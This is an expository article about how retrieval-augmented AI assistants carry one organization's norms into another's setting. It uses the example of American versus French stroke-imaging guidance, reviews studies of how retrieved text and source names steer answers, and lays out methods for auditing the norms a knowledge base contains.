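# How AI Systems Import Other Organizations' Norms Through Shared Knowledge Bases

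## How one organization's norms enter another's AI system

Many organizations now run AI systems that look things up before they answer. A hospital's assistant searches clinical guidelines, a platform's moderation tool searches a rulebook, and a company's software agent searches technical manuals. The knowledge base is the collection that the system searches, and the deployer is the organization that runs the system. The deployer often neither wrote the collection nor controls it. Several independent organizations draw on the same guidelines or reference works, which makes the collection a shared knowledge base. It contains facts as well as norms, which are the units, cut-off points and priorities of whoever wrote the documents. An answer based on those documents can carry the norms into a place where people follow different ones.

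A clinician in Lille, France, might ask an assistant which scan to order for a patient with a suspected stroke. Most strokes come from a blocked artery in the brain and the rest from a burst one. Thrombolysis, which dissolves the clot in a blocked artery, can be disastrous if the patient is bleeding, so the clinician needs to know which kind of stroke it is before treating it. Computed tomography (CT) uses X-rays and is quick, while magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) usually takes longer but shows more. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) reports that US protocols put CT first, to rule out bleeding and start treatment, while French pathways favour early MRI, which helps to find the cause and predict the outcome. The paper attributes this difference to trade-offs among radiation, cost, diagnostic yield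 and time to treatment.

The French preference for MRI is long-standing. In its 2009 recommendations on early stroke care, the Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), France's national health authority, asked hospitals to favour MRI as far as possible. HAS's *Guide du parcours de santé* (2025) repeats the advice and gives reasons: MRI shows a blockage from the first hours, measures the damaged area, rules out conditions that look like a stroke, and identifies some patients who woke up with symptoms and can still have thrombolysis.

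The American preference for CT is weaker than the usual contrast suggests. Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *2026 guideline for the early management of patients with acute ischemic stroke*, accept either CT or MRI in their formal recommendation. They favor CT in the commentary, calling CT-based protocols "more efficient and generalizable", but allow for MRI in well-resourced hospitals that can do it about as fast.

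Hospitals differ more in practice than the written guidance does, at least in the two regions studied in *Hemorrhagic transformation during inter-hospital transfer for thrombectomy* (Seners, Ter Schiphorst and colleagues, 2026). The study followed patients whom smaller hospitals had sent to Stanford or Montpellier for possible clot removal. All 18 referring hospitals on the American side routinely used CT for the first scan, and all 5 on the French side used MRI. Stanford itself scanned the arriving patients with MRI, so the difference is not strictly between countries. Either choice is defensible, and the *Stroke Action Plan for Europe 2018–2030 (SAP-E)*, which calls for an immediate scan, accepts both.

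### Conventions, thresholds and value judgments

Norms come in three kinds, which cause different problems. A convention is an agreed way of doing or expressing something, such as the order of day and month in a date. In Paris, 4/3 means 4 March, while in Boston it means April 3. A threshold is a number at which action starts or becomes allowed, such as the minimum age for buying wine, which is 18 in France and 21 in the United States. A value judgment is a decision about what matters more. For example, whoever sets a smoke alarm's sensitivity decides how many false alarms a household should put up with to catch one more fire.

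Medical references contain all three. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, has a US and an International edition. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two differ in drug names and in the national guidelines they rely on. The painkiller that Americans call acetaminophen is paracetamol under the international naming scheme, which is purely a convention. The time limit for thrombolysis in stroke guidelines is a threshold. HAS describes the treatment as possible up to 9 hours after symptoms begin, subject to imaging, whereas Prabhakaran and colleagues describe scans that can help to select patients for it up to 24 hours after they were last seen well. Whether to use CT or MRI first is largely a value judgment that weighs speed and wide availability against diagnostic detail.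 Value judgments are the hardest of the three to spot because they usually look like any other recommendation, whereas an unfamiliar unit is easier to notice.

### From the question to the answer

Assistants like the one in Lille usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which then writes the answer. Weber (2026) describes the common form of this design in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*.

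The maintainer, the organization that decides what goes into a shared knowledge base, first chooses the documents. Software then extracts the text and cuts it into short passages. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing*, consider 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) enough for question answering, which is roughly one paragraph. A long guideline is therefore split into many passages. A second, smaller model, the embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A database stores and indexes the vectors.

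When the clinician types "Which scan first for a suspected stroke?", the same embedding model turns the question into a vector too, and the system looks for the passages that lie closest to it. A typical measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q,c)=\frac{q\cdot c}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

Here *q* is the vector of the question and *c* is the vector of a passage, and the score is higher when their directions are closer. The system ranks the passages by score and pastes the top few (five, for example) into the prompt next to the question. The language model then writes the answer. Weber points out that the model plays no part in retrieval in this form of RAG. In a newer form, agentic RAG, the model decides what to look for, using web search or database queries as tools.

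### Four points of entry

An outside norm can enter the Lille answer through the collection, the ranking, the wording of a passage or the model's training.

The choice of collection does much to determine whose norms an AI system follows. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes an assistant instructed to answer only from the guidelines of NICE, which issues clinical guidance in the UK. Its answers should therefore reflect British norms, which suits a British hospital, and the source of those norms is clear. Buying one edition of BMJ Best Practice also means choosing a set of norms, though the buyer may not think of it that way. Collections that a vendor has assembled for breadth are harder to judge. If the vendor included many American guidelines but left out the HAS guide, no search will find the French advice.

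Even if the knowledge base contains the HAS guide, its passages must still rank high enough to be retrieved. The formula above compares wording and meaning, and has no term for who issued a passage or for whom. An American paragraph on the first scan in suspected stroke directly addresses the clinician's question, so it may well score as high as the French one or higher. If there are fifteen American passages on the subject, three French ones and room for five, the French preference may never reach the model, and the clinician may not learn that there was a choice. *ARCagent* (2026), a paper on answering clinical questions where guidelines conflict, points out that standard RAG returns the most relevant passage without detecting that authoritative sources contradict one another.

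A passage can also lose its context when a guideline is split into fragments, because guidelines rarely repeat in every paragraph which country or type of hospital they apply to. In the published layout of the American commentary on CT and MRI, the sentence that allows for MRI breaks off at the foot of a page. Its conditions (a high-resource setting and a similar time to imaging) follow on the next page, separated from the first part by a figure and table headings. A program that splits the text at page breaks would store the permission in one fragment and the conditions in another. The French guide advises preferring MRI in one paragraph, but the next subsection, on patients who arrive within four and a half hours, states that either scan can tell a bleed from a blockage. If that subsection is retrieved alone, HAS appears to have no preference.

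When the search finds nothing, or finds only something neutral like the European plan's acceptance of either scan, the model falls back on its model default, the norm it learned in training. Bergamaschi and colleagues warn that models trained mostly on American medical text may default to American conventions. When Bazerbachi and colleagues gave three general-purpose models no guideline to follow, each model's answers matched the US recommendation in 27 of 30 cases. In agentic RAG, the default could take effect earlier, since a model that already favours CT may word its searches around CT.

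The right repair depends on which of the four let the norm in. Adding the HAS guide to the collection does nothing if the system then ranks it too low to be used. The same problem occurs outside medicine. A programming agent that loads an agent skill, a reusable folder of written instructions, takes on the working habits of whoever wrote it.

### Mismatch, error and poisoning

The local rule is the norm that binds the deployer's community or that the community has chosen. A mismatch occurs when the system applies a norm that differs from the local rule. People who run these systems already worry about false, outdated and malicious text, but the defences against those mostly don't catch mismatches.

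Fact-checking fails because there may be no false statement to find. The two stroke guidelines hardly disagree on the relevant facts. HAS holds that CT and MRI detect bleeding with the same sensitivity, and Prabhakaran and colleagues cite evidence that MRI is as accurate as CT at detecting a bleed in the first six hours. Both call for the scan within about 25 minutes of arrival. The American guidance is right for the hospitals it was written for, and a checker could find nothing to correct in the retrieved passage.

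Preferring recent documents, the obvious fix for outdated text, makes the Lille case worse. The American guideline dates from 2026 and the French guide from October 2025, so the system would pick the American one. However, it is not always clear whether a norm is outdated or just different. The gap between 9 and 24 hours could reflect French caution or evidence that HAS had not yet taken up. Someone who knows the field would have to judge which, because the two passages alone don't provide enough information.

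In a poisoning attack, an attacker plants text in a knowledge base to change the answers. Defences against poisoning check for forged or tampered documents, but the American guideline is authentic, its authors had the authority to issue it, and nobody meant to mislead anyone in Lille.

Research on conflicts between retrieved sources is closer to this problem. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) proposes a set of categories for them, and *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reprints the definitions: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions or research outcomes, outdated information, and misinformation. The Lille question fits best under complementary information, which covers questions that have several valid answers because they leave something out. The clinician left out "in France", probably because it seemed too obvious to type. But these categories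 describe only how the retrieved passages relate to one another. If all five passages are American, they agree and are classified as "no conflict", even though the answer contradicts the local rule.

Even with passages from both sides in view, a search for flat contradictions would miss most of the differences. In *Auditing Institutional Heterogeneity for Generative AI in Patient Education*, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) used a language model to compare, in pairs, the answers that 102 handbooks from 23 American transplant centres gave to the same patient questions. Both handbooks had an answer in 156,876 pairs. The advice differed in substance in 19.8% of those, on matters such as lifting weights, gardening or the timing of a pregnancy. Only 87 pairs contradicted each other outright. The 19.8% is approximate, since two human annotators agreed with the model's labels 71% and 76.5% of the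 time on a sample, but outright contradictions were clearly rare. Li and colleagues add that the differences may be appropriate to their clinical contexts, and that an assistant loses those contexts when it blends the sources. The centres were all in one country, so a national edition of a reference work would not have removed the problem.

A mismatch, once found, still has to be judged, because the outside norm may be the better one. Bazerbachi and colleagues regard the American lean of their models as a clinical and legal risk, but they concede that a recommendation from elsewhere might in theory serve patients better than strict adherence to the local guideline. On stroke imaging, the evidence leans slightly towards the French approach. In *Efficacy and safety of magnetic resonance imaging- vs. computed tomography-guided reperfusion*, Afreen, Sámano Sánchez and colleagues (2026) pooled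 studies with about 27,000 patients and found 28% lower mortality where MRI had guided the treatment. They decline to call MRI definitively superior, because the two groups differed from the start and the published studies showed signs of bias.

Lausanne's university hospital, in Switzerland, switched from CT first to MRI first in May 2018. *Moving From CT to MRI Paradigm in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Rapillo, Dunet and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,486 stroke patients from before the switch with the same number from after it. Among patients who received thrombolysis, the share who turned out not to have had a stroke fell from 8.6% to 4.3%. Fewer patients needed further scans later in their stay (60.1%, down from 79.0%). Candidates for thrombolysis waited two minutes longer for their scan, and disability after three months was about the same. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other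 causes, but on these figures the hospital gained something by dropping its old norm. It switched when a new MRI scanner went into service inside the emergency department. A hospital whose only MRI scanner is in another building could lose far more than two minutes by adopting the same rule.

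## How strongly retrieved text steers the answer

Suppose the hospital in Lille notices that its assistant keeps recommending CT first, and someone proposes deleting the American guideline from the knowledge base. How much that would change depends on how often the search retrieves an American passage (*r*), how often the answer follows the passage when it is there (*f*), and how often the model recommends CT when it is not (*d*, the model default). The share of answers that carry the American norm is then:

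$$S = r f + (1-r)\,d$$

With invented values of 0.6 for *r*, 0.9 for *f* and 0.8 for *d*, the share *S* is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86. Deleting the American passages brings *r* to zero, but if the hospital adds nothing in their place, *S* only falls to 0.80, which means four answers in five still agree with the deleted guideline.

Rearranging the formula as *S* = *d* + *r*(*f* − *d*) separates the model's own contribution from what the passages add. Here they add 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 percentage points. If the model recommended CT only 20% of the time by default, the same passages would add 42 points, and deleting them would be well worth the effort.

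Replacing the passages lowers the American share of answers more than deleting them does. Suppose French passages took their place, were retrieved just as often, and determined the answer 90% of the time. The American share would drop to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38, counting every answer that departs from the French passage as American. Most of that 0.38 would come from questions for which the search found nothing useful, so improving the search would be the next step.

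A default of 0.8 is plausible, since the models that Bazerbachi and colleagues tested without a guideline sided with the US recommendation even more often. But the default matters only if the system answers when its search finds nothing, and products differ widely on this. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial systems on questions that their knowledge bases could not answer. The systems fell back on what the model had learned in training in 0% to 98% of cases, depending on the system's policy. A hospital could make its assistant decline such questions, which would remove the default's contribution but leave more questions unanswered.

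### Removing and swapping passages

A deployer can estimate all three quantities with a set of questions on which the outside norm and the local rule give different answers. To estimate *r*, staff run the questions through the live system and count how often an outside passage reaches the model. To estimate *f*, they skip the search and paste the outside passage into the prompt themselves, and to estimate *d*, they run the same prompt without the passage. Each question needs several runs, because the same prompt can produce different answers.

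The citations under an answer are a poor substitute for these tests because they show at most that a passage was available. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* reports that 98% of one product's wrong answers cited sources. Usually, the model had answered even though the retrieved text did not settle the question.

Even *f* can mislead, because it includes answers that would have been the same without the passage. Staff can correct for this by replacing the American paragraph with a French one of similar length and style and changing nothing else. If 85 answers out of 100 switch from CT to MRI, the retrieved text determines most of the answers. If only 20 switch, the model's default is strong, and adding French guidance will change few answers. The formula also leaves out the case where the search returns both paragraphs. That case needs its own test, with the order of the paragraphs reversed in half the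 runs.

### Collections that lean one way

Researchers have run swaps of this kind on a large scale, though mostly with stereotypes. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, used a set of questions about people from different social groups. In one, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is who the secretary was. The story doesn't include enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". Another version adds a sentence that identifies the secretary.

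The knowledge base held 64,142 single-sentence documents, which the researchers could restrict to stereotypes ("women can't drive") or to their reversals ("men can't drive"). The system retrieved ten at a time. Each model's score was the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of counter-stereotyped ones. On gender questions that had no settled answer, the stereotyped collection raised the score of all 16 models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's score rose from −0.45 without retrieval to 12.21, and that of o4-mini, a reasoning model, rose from 2.12 to 9.67. The reversed collection lowered the score of 13 models but raised o4-mini's to 4.81, so retrieval itself seems to account for part of that model's increase with the stereotyped collection.

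The pattern was similar in Chinese and Japanese, with machine-translated documents. On the Chinese gender questions, the average score was 8.96 without retrieval, 31.76 when the retrieved documents contained stereotypes, and −8.33 when they contained the reversed stereotypes. In a separate English test, three passages were enough to raise the score sharply, and using more than five added little.

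The collection mattered far less when the story itself settled the answer. The Lille question doesn't name the country, so it resembles the version that left the answer open. Adding "in France" might weaken the influence of the American passages, but Zhang and colleagues did not test anything like that.

A small share of slanted documents can bias a model's answers. In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built collections in which the share of unfair samples ranged from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20%, and connected them to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models. The models gave biased answers even when only 20% of the samples were unfair. Removing only the samples about well-known biases, such as race and gender, did not ensure fair answers on race and gender, because the remaining samples about other groups still had an effect.

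Fairness suffered even when every sample in the collection was fair. Hu and colleagues attribute this to greater confidence. With retrieved text in the prompt, the models chose "I do not know" less often and instead gave an answer that was sometimes biased. The default therefore depends partly on whether the prompt contains retrieved text, so a deployer that measures *d* with an empty prompt may get too low a figure. It would be better to measure it with some harmless passages left in place.

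The medical evidence of this kind is weaker than it first appears. In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026) collected 1,117 academic articles on COVID-19. Some promoted disputed treatments such as hydroxychloroquine, and others followed the position of health authorities. The researchers sorted the articles into viewpoints by statistical analysis of their vocabulary and used the 30 texts that expressed those viewpoints most strongly in their tests. Four models answered 36 questions with and without passages from the matching viewpoint. The researchers compared the answers with the texts by cosine similarity, the same measure that search systems use. With retrieval, the answers' average similarity to articles endorsing the disputed drugs rose from 0.80 to 0.87. Similarity to articles on the pandemic's psychological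 effects rose from 0.73 to 0.83, and similarity to articles on research ethics stayed at 0.78.

However, the prompt told the models to use only the retrieved text and to ignore what they already knew, so the rise in similarity partly reflects that instruction. Cosine similarity also measures shared wording and subject matter, not endorsement. An answer that set out the case for hydroxychloroquine in order to reject it could score high. In the paper's own example, Gemini 2.0 Flash, working without retrieved passages, rejected the drug under the ordinary prompt and supported it under a prompt that asked for a particular viewpoint. Yet its answers as a group were less similar to the pro-treatment articles under the second prompt (0.75) than under the first (0.81). The models are also old (one is GPT-3.5), and the paper's text and table disagree on which differences are statistically significant.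 The paper is reasonable evidence that retrieved text changes what models write about, but poor evidence that it changes what they recommend.

### The lean of the search itself

Retrieval from a balanced collection can still return one-sided passages, because the embedding model that matches questions to passages is itself biased. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this bias affects the answer. Some of its questions could be answered equally well with a man's or a woman's name, such as a request for a famous athlete who had broken several records. Others offered a liberal and a conservative position on a political controversy. Neither choice is a factual error, so these questions are closer to conflicts of norms than those in most research in this area.

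They scored each component from −1 (entirely male, or entirely liberal) to 1 (entirely female, or entirely conservative). They then retrained the embedding model many times over to give it different leanings, and connected 40 of the resulting versions to six language models. The results fell close to a straight line:

$$R_b = s\,E_b + L_b + \varepsilon$$

Here *R_b* is the lean of the answers, *E_b* is the lean of the retrieved passages, *L_b* is the lean of the language model without retrieval, and *ε* is noise. The sensitivity, *s*, is the share of any change in the passages' lean that carries over to the answers. The equation has the same form as *S* = *d* + *r*(*f* − *d*), with *s* in place of *f* − *d*.

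Sensitivity to the retrieved passages was high on the gender questions, but lower and more varied between models on the political ones. Models with a strong initial lean were not necessarily less responsive. Mistral started far to the liberal side (−0.81) and still responded to the passages more than the Gemma models, which started near the centre. Deployers therefore can't predict how a model will respond to the documents they supply from how it answers without them. They have to test each kind of norm separately, and test again whenever the model changes.

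Balanced passages did not produce balanced answers either. Llama 3.1 405B had a default lean of −0.57 on the gender questions, and its answers came out even only when the retrieved passages leaned the other way, at about +0.32. Similarly, a hospital whose model defaults to American practice might need search results that clearly favour French guidance, since the answers would still lean American with an even mix. The embedding model that offset Llama's default had only 109 million parameters, compared with Llama's 405 billion. When Kim and colleagues changed the mix of documents instead of the embedding model, the lean of the answers again moved roughly in proportion, except with an embedding model that they had retrained too heavily.

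### When a passage contradicts the model or another passage

In the athlete questions, the model had little reason to reject the passage. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested passages that a model should reject. They took 500 questions that many people get wrong, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and supplied the popular misconception as the only retrieved text. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 15.0% correctly. The researchers describe this as a worst case. They did not ask the same questions without the text, so the size of the drop is unknown.

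A milder test used a model to alter the passages for 2,250 questions, for example by swapping a name or shifting a date. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% correctly, and three Claude models scored between 76.0% and 79.4%. The comparison may favor Claude because Gemini wrote the alterations. Telling Gemini to override the passage where it conflicted with established facts raised its score to 73.5%. That instruction would not help the Lille hospital much, because no established fact contradicts a preference for CT.

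A longer procedure worked better on the altered passages. Gemini had to state its own answer, compare it with the passage's and identify the claim on which they differed, which raised its accuracy to 78.1%. But on unaltered passages its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.2%. General suspicion of retrieved text would also weaken the French guide's influence on answers, along with the American one's.

*IRB* (2026), a paper on generating tests of factual accuracy, reports a more reassuring result. When the search failed, models that already knew the right answer mostly kept to it, and reasoning models did best. The two results are compatible because *IRB* counts a search as correct only if it finds all the documents needed, so many of its failed searches probably gave the model unhelpful passages, whereas Chen and colleagues supplied passages that asserted the wrong answer. An outside norm is more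 like the passages Chen and colleagues used, since the American paragraph answers the clinician's question directly and confidently.

Two passages can also contradict each other. In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested six models, all now old, by putting one passage in the user's question and presenting another as the database's, with one of the two altered to give a wrong answer. The models made more errors when the false passage was the user's, about three times as many in the most extreme case. Most did little better than chance when asked which passage to trust. If a hospital has filled its knowledge base with French guidelines, a clinician who pastes a paragraph from an American one into the question could therefore lead the model to follow the American guideline instead.

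Numbers caused the most errors, probably because a false number fits its surroundings. If someone changes "Egypt" to "New York", the deserts and pyramids in the rest of the passage reveal the change, but nothing near "24 hours" shows that the local limit is 9. So thresholds may be the norms that a model is least able to recognise as out of place.

### The name attached to a passage

Retrieved passages often come with a publisher's name or web address, which affects the outcome separately from the text. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models by giving them pairs of items with the same meaning but different source names and asking which was better. The larger models had strong preferences and mostly agreed on them. Preferences also varied by subject. Models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine*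 96% of the time for health topics but only 19% for computer vision.

The name therefore works as a rough sign of expertise. The experiment did not test whether it also works as a sign of jurisdiction, which would lead a model to favour a French authority for a patient in France.

Khan and colleagues then had a model choose among a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each of 3,855 real news events, with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Showing the names changed the model's choices. Swapping them shifted the balance again, with right-leaning articles chosen more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Instructing the model not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the skew and sometimes made it worse.

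In those tests the researchers supplied the articles, but in *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) let agents do their own web searches. They gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. A separate model, which could not see where the results came from, checked which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements, and rotated the list so that every result appeared in every position. Each model preferred some sites and avoided others, and the models mostly agreed on which. For instance, all 12 favoured Walmart, while only two favoured Target.

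These preferences could outweigh quality. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one. The agent chose the worse item 68% of the time at the median when that item came from a preferred site and the better one came from an avoided site. It chose the worse item 19% of the time when both sites were neutral, and 2% of the time when the worse item came from an avoided site and the better one from a preferred site.

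Hiding the web addresses and site names weakened the preference for some sites over others. The scores of preferred sites fell by 5.8 percentage points on average, and those of avoided sites rose by 5.9. Hiding the address alone produced most of this change. Changing the name had a larger effect in a separate test, where agents chose between two equally suitable items whose labels the researchers could swap. Depending on the model, the agents picked the same product 19 to 65 points more often under the preferred label. The difference was 3 to 24 points for hotels and 9 to 21 for research papers.

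The name mattered more when the text lacked relevant information. When a request set a price limit and the listing gave no price, agents sometimes reasoned that the preferred shop was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings cut the preferred item's share by 3 to 28 points in the five models tested. A guideline passage that has lost its statement of scope has a similar gap, which an agent could fill by relying on the reputation of the organization that wrote the norm.

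Telling the agents that a web address had nothing to do with price barely changed their choices, but telling them that the avoided shop was usually cheap cut the preferred item's share by 7 to 23 points. Khan and colleagues similarly found that appeals for impartiality failed, while an instruction to put price first raised GPT-4.1 Nano's choice of the cheapest Amazon seller from 48.4% to 70%. Models seem to respond better when told what to prefer than when told to be impartial.

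Training can give a model a new preference for one source over another. Song and colleagues trained three small models on choices between products from invented shops, where one shop had the better product 80% of the time. When the products were equally good, the trained models still picked that shop 70% to 75% of the time. Training on medical text in which American guidelines usually accompany the approved answer could similarly lead a model to favor those guidelines, although the experiment covered only shopping.

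### From stereotypes and shopping to norms

These experiments measured stereotypes, political lean, factual errors and choices between items. None tested one authority's threshold or treatment preference against another's, so none gives a value of *f* for the hospital in Lille.

Retrieved text may well steer norms more easily than it steers stereotypes or popular misconceptions. Developers train models to avoid stereotypes, and popular misconceptions contradict facts that appear many times in the training data. Neither obstacle applies to a norm such as an American time limit for thrombolysis. The high sensitivity on the athlete questions, where either answer was acceptable, fits this explanation. But retrieved text changed the models' answers less on the political questions, which also had no single right answer. It might shift conventions more easily than value judgments, in which case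 one overall figure for a system would hide the difference.

However, several of the experiments were designed to produce large effects, using a single misleading passage, a collection that all leaned one way, or a prompt that told the model not to use other knowledge. Real collections are more mixed. Many of the models tested are also out of date, though newer ones are not obviously less susceptible. The agents in Song and colleagues' study included recent models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and within the Qwen and Llama families the newer models had stronger source preferences.

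The direction of the effect is better established than its size. When researchers swapped only the documents, answers generally moved towards the new text, and when they swapped the names, choices moved towards the preferred name. A deployer has to measure how far its particular system moves on a particular norm, using questions on which the two sets of rules disagree.

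## Listing the norms a knowledge base carries

A deployer has to know where the outside norms and the local rules disagree before it can write questions on those points. To find out, it needs an inventory, a table that lists each norm in the knowledge base beside the local rule on the same point. The inventory is meant to find differences that nobody has noticed yet. The hospital in Lille knows about its CT and MRI differences only because someone noticed the assistant's answers.

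### Building the table

The first step is to list each source and its issuing body, the organization that wrote the norm and had the authority to set it for some population. HAS is the issuing body of the French stroke guide. A review article in a leading journal may recommend a treatment just as firmly, but neither the journal nor the article's authors can set rules for a hospital, so the article has a publisher but no issuing body. Staff should record this difference because a publisher's name influences a model's output even when the publisher has no authority over the hospital.

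Each passage then needs a scope label that records the norm's issuer, jurisdiction, population, and date, and whether it is binding or advisory. One label per document is too coarse. A single label for the whole American stroke guideline, for example, would mark the commentary's preference for CT as a formal recommendation.

Staff then extract the sentences that prescribe an action, rank options or set a number. They enter the advice to prefer MRI in the table but leave out "MRI shows a blockage from the first hours" because it only states a fact. They compare each norm with the local rules and mark it as agreeing, conflicting or having no local counterpart. In the rows below, the stroke guidance and the minimum ages for buying wine are real, but the shop, the software company and their documents are invented.

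| Deployer | Norm in the knowledge base | Scope label | Local rule | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital in Lille | Favour CT for the first stroke scan | American Heart Association; United States; suspected stroke; 2026; advisory (commentary only) | HAS, 2025: favour MRI as far as possible | Conflicts |
| French online wine shop | Refuse buyers under 21 | American vendor's rulebook, following US law; United States; all buyers; no date; binding there | Minimum age is 18 | Conflicts |
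| Software company | Make no edits unrelated to the change under review | Author of a public code-review skill; no stated jurisdiction; any project; 2026; advisory | None in writing | No local counterpart |

The wine shop could satisfy both rules by turning away customers under 21, though it would lose some lawful sales. An American shop using a French rulebook would break the law. The hospital can't do both scans first. Noting whether one action can satisfy both rules therefore helps staff decide which conflicts to deal with soonest. The two stroke guidelines also agree on how soon after arrival to scan, which would go in a row marked "agrees".

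A norm with no local counterpart on the list may still cause harm. The company may have no rule on unrelated edits, or it may have one that everybody knows but is not written down. Unwritten rules seem to be common in software. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) cites a study of 2,303 files that give coding agents background on a project, only 14.5% of which specified governance and security constraints. Bakal, who works at Yahoo, writes that an agent without this information acts on general habits it learned from public code, is corrected, and then breaks another rule it had no way of knowing. Staff may need to interview senior colleagues to fill in the "local rule" column reliably.

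### Letting a language model do the reading

Few hospitals can spare people to read thousands of pages this way, but a language model can make the first pass. It reads each passage and extracts the sentences that prescribe, rank or set a number, along with their conditions, units and strength of wording ("must", "should" or "may"). If the model has to quote each sentence exactly, ordinary software can catch invented rules by checking the quotes against the source. This check doesn't catch rules the model missed, so someone still has to read a few passages in full and count the omissions.

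Finding contradictions is harder because a collection of 10,000 passages contains almost 50 million pairs, too many to compare one by one. Software can instead search for the few local rules closest in meaning to each extracted norm and have the model compare only those with the norm. This requires fewer comparisons, but the model never checks a pair that the search missed.

Measured accuracy is moderate on realistic documents. Li and colleagues' annotators disagreed with about a quarter of the model's labels on the transplant handbooks, so a reviewer who accepted every label would make many mistakes.

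Models do better on short texts with a clear-cut question. In *SkillSeam*, Kang (2026) gave a small model pairs of agent skills and asked whether both skills were responsible for the same job. The model reported a conflict in 14 of the 16 pairs where they were, and in none of the 16 where each skill had its own job. Each skill had only two sections, and the overlap was deliberate, so the result is weak evidence of how models would handle a guideline of several hundred pages.

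Even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when real contradictions are rare. A checker that caught all 87 outright contradictions among the 156,876 pairs of handbook answers, but wrongly flagged 1% of the other pairs, would raise about 1,570 false alarms. Only one flag in 19 would be real. Looser differences in advice were far more common in the handbooks, so a checker that looked for those would waste less of the reviewers' time.

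People have to catch the errors that change what a rule means. A model may drop a permission's condition, shortening "MRI, in well-resourced hospitals that can do it about as fast" to "MRI", or it may change "may" to "should". It may also mistakenly report a conflict between two rules that apply to different patients, or between a current rule and one that its issuer has replaced. Wrong numbers are especially easy to overlook, so if time is short, reviewers could check every threshold and every rule marked as binding, and only a sample of the rest.

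### How many documents to read

A deployer that can't read everything can read a random sample. If a share *p* of the documents conflict with local rules, the chance that a sample of *n* documents includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the sample has to satisfy:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With *p* at 2%, the answer is 148.3, so the deployer needs 149 documents. This assumes that the reader recognises every conflict. A reader who recognises only three in four would find conflicts in 1.5% of documents, and so needs 199. Finding no conflicts in the sample makes a rate above 2% unlikely, but a collection of 10,000 documents could still contain 200 with conflicts.

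A plain random sample also gives a passage the system retrieves every day the same weight as one it has never retrieved. Suppose a knowledge base holds 10,000 passages, 200 of which conflict with local rules. The 100 most popular passages account for half of all retrievals, and ten of them conflict. A passage picked at random has a 2% chance of conflicting. If staff pick from the retrieval log instead, where each passage appears once per retrieval, the chance rises to about 6% (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1.9%, if the other passages share the remaining retrievals evenly). They then need only 49 picks for the same 95% chance of finding at least one conflict.

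The weighted sample estimates how often a conflicting passage reaches the model, which matters more to the people who read the answers than how many such passages are stored. But the log contains only questions people have already asked, so a rare emergency may hardly appear in it, and a new system has no log at all. To cover what the log misses, staff can run a list of typical questions through the search and read everything on the few topics where a wrong threshold could kill someone.

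### OpenEvidence and the view from outside

All of this assumes that the deployer can see the documents, but with a commercial product it often can't. A prominent example is OpenEvidence, an AI reference tool that answers clinicians' questions from medical literature, with citations, and is free to verified health professionals in the United States. Paragi (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, repeats the company's figure that more than 40% of American physicians use the tool daily, and notes that nobody has published how the company defines or samples daily use. Its reach is growing. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, describes an offer of free systemwide deployments. Landi (2026), in *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI*, reports plans to bring the tool to physicians in low- and middle-income countries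 in Africa and Asia.

OpenEvidence built its collection through agreements with publishers and guideline bodies. Its partners include the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), the *JAMA* journals and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres whose guidelines set out treatment step by step. *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* (Nobes, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) adds Wiley and the Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of many studies, to this list.

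An outsider can therefore start listing the issuing bodies. Besides NCCN, Paragi names nine guideline bodies and medical societies. Eight are American, including the American College of Cardiology and the American Diabetes Association. The ninth, the Global Initiative for Asthma (GINA), writes asthma guidance for use worldwide. Even this list is uncertain. *OpenEvidence*, a review for medical librarians (Philip and Kurian, 2026), counts the *Lancet* among the partner journals, but Paragi's table omits it.

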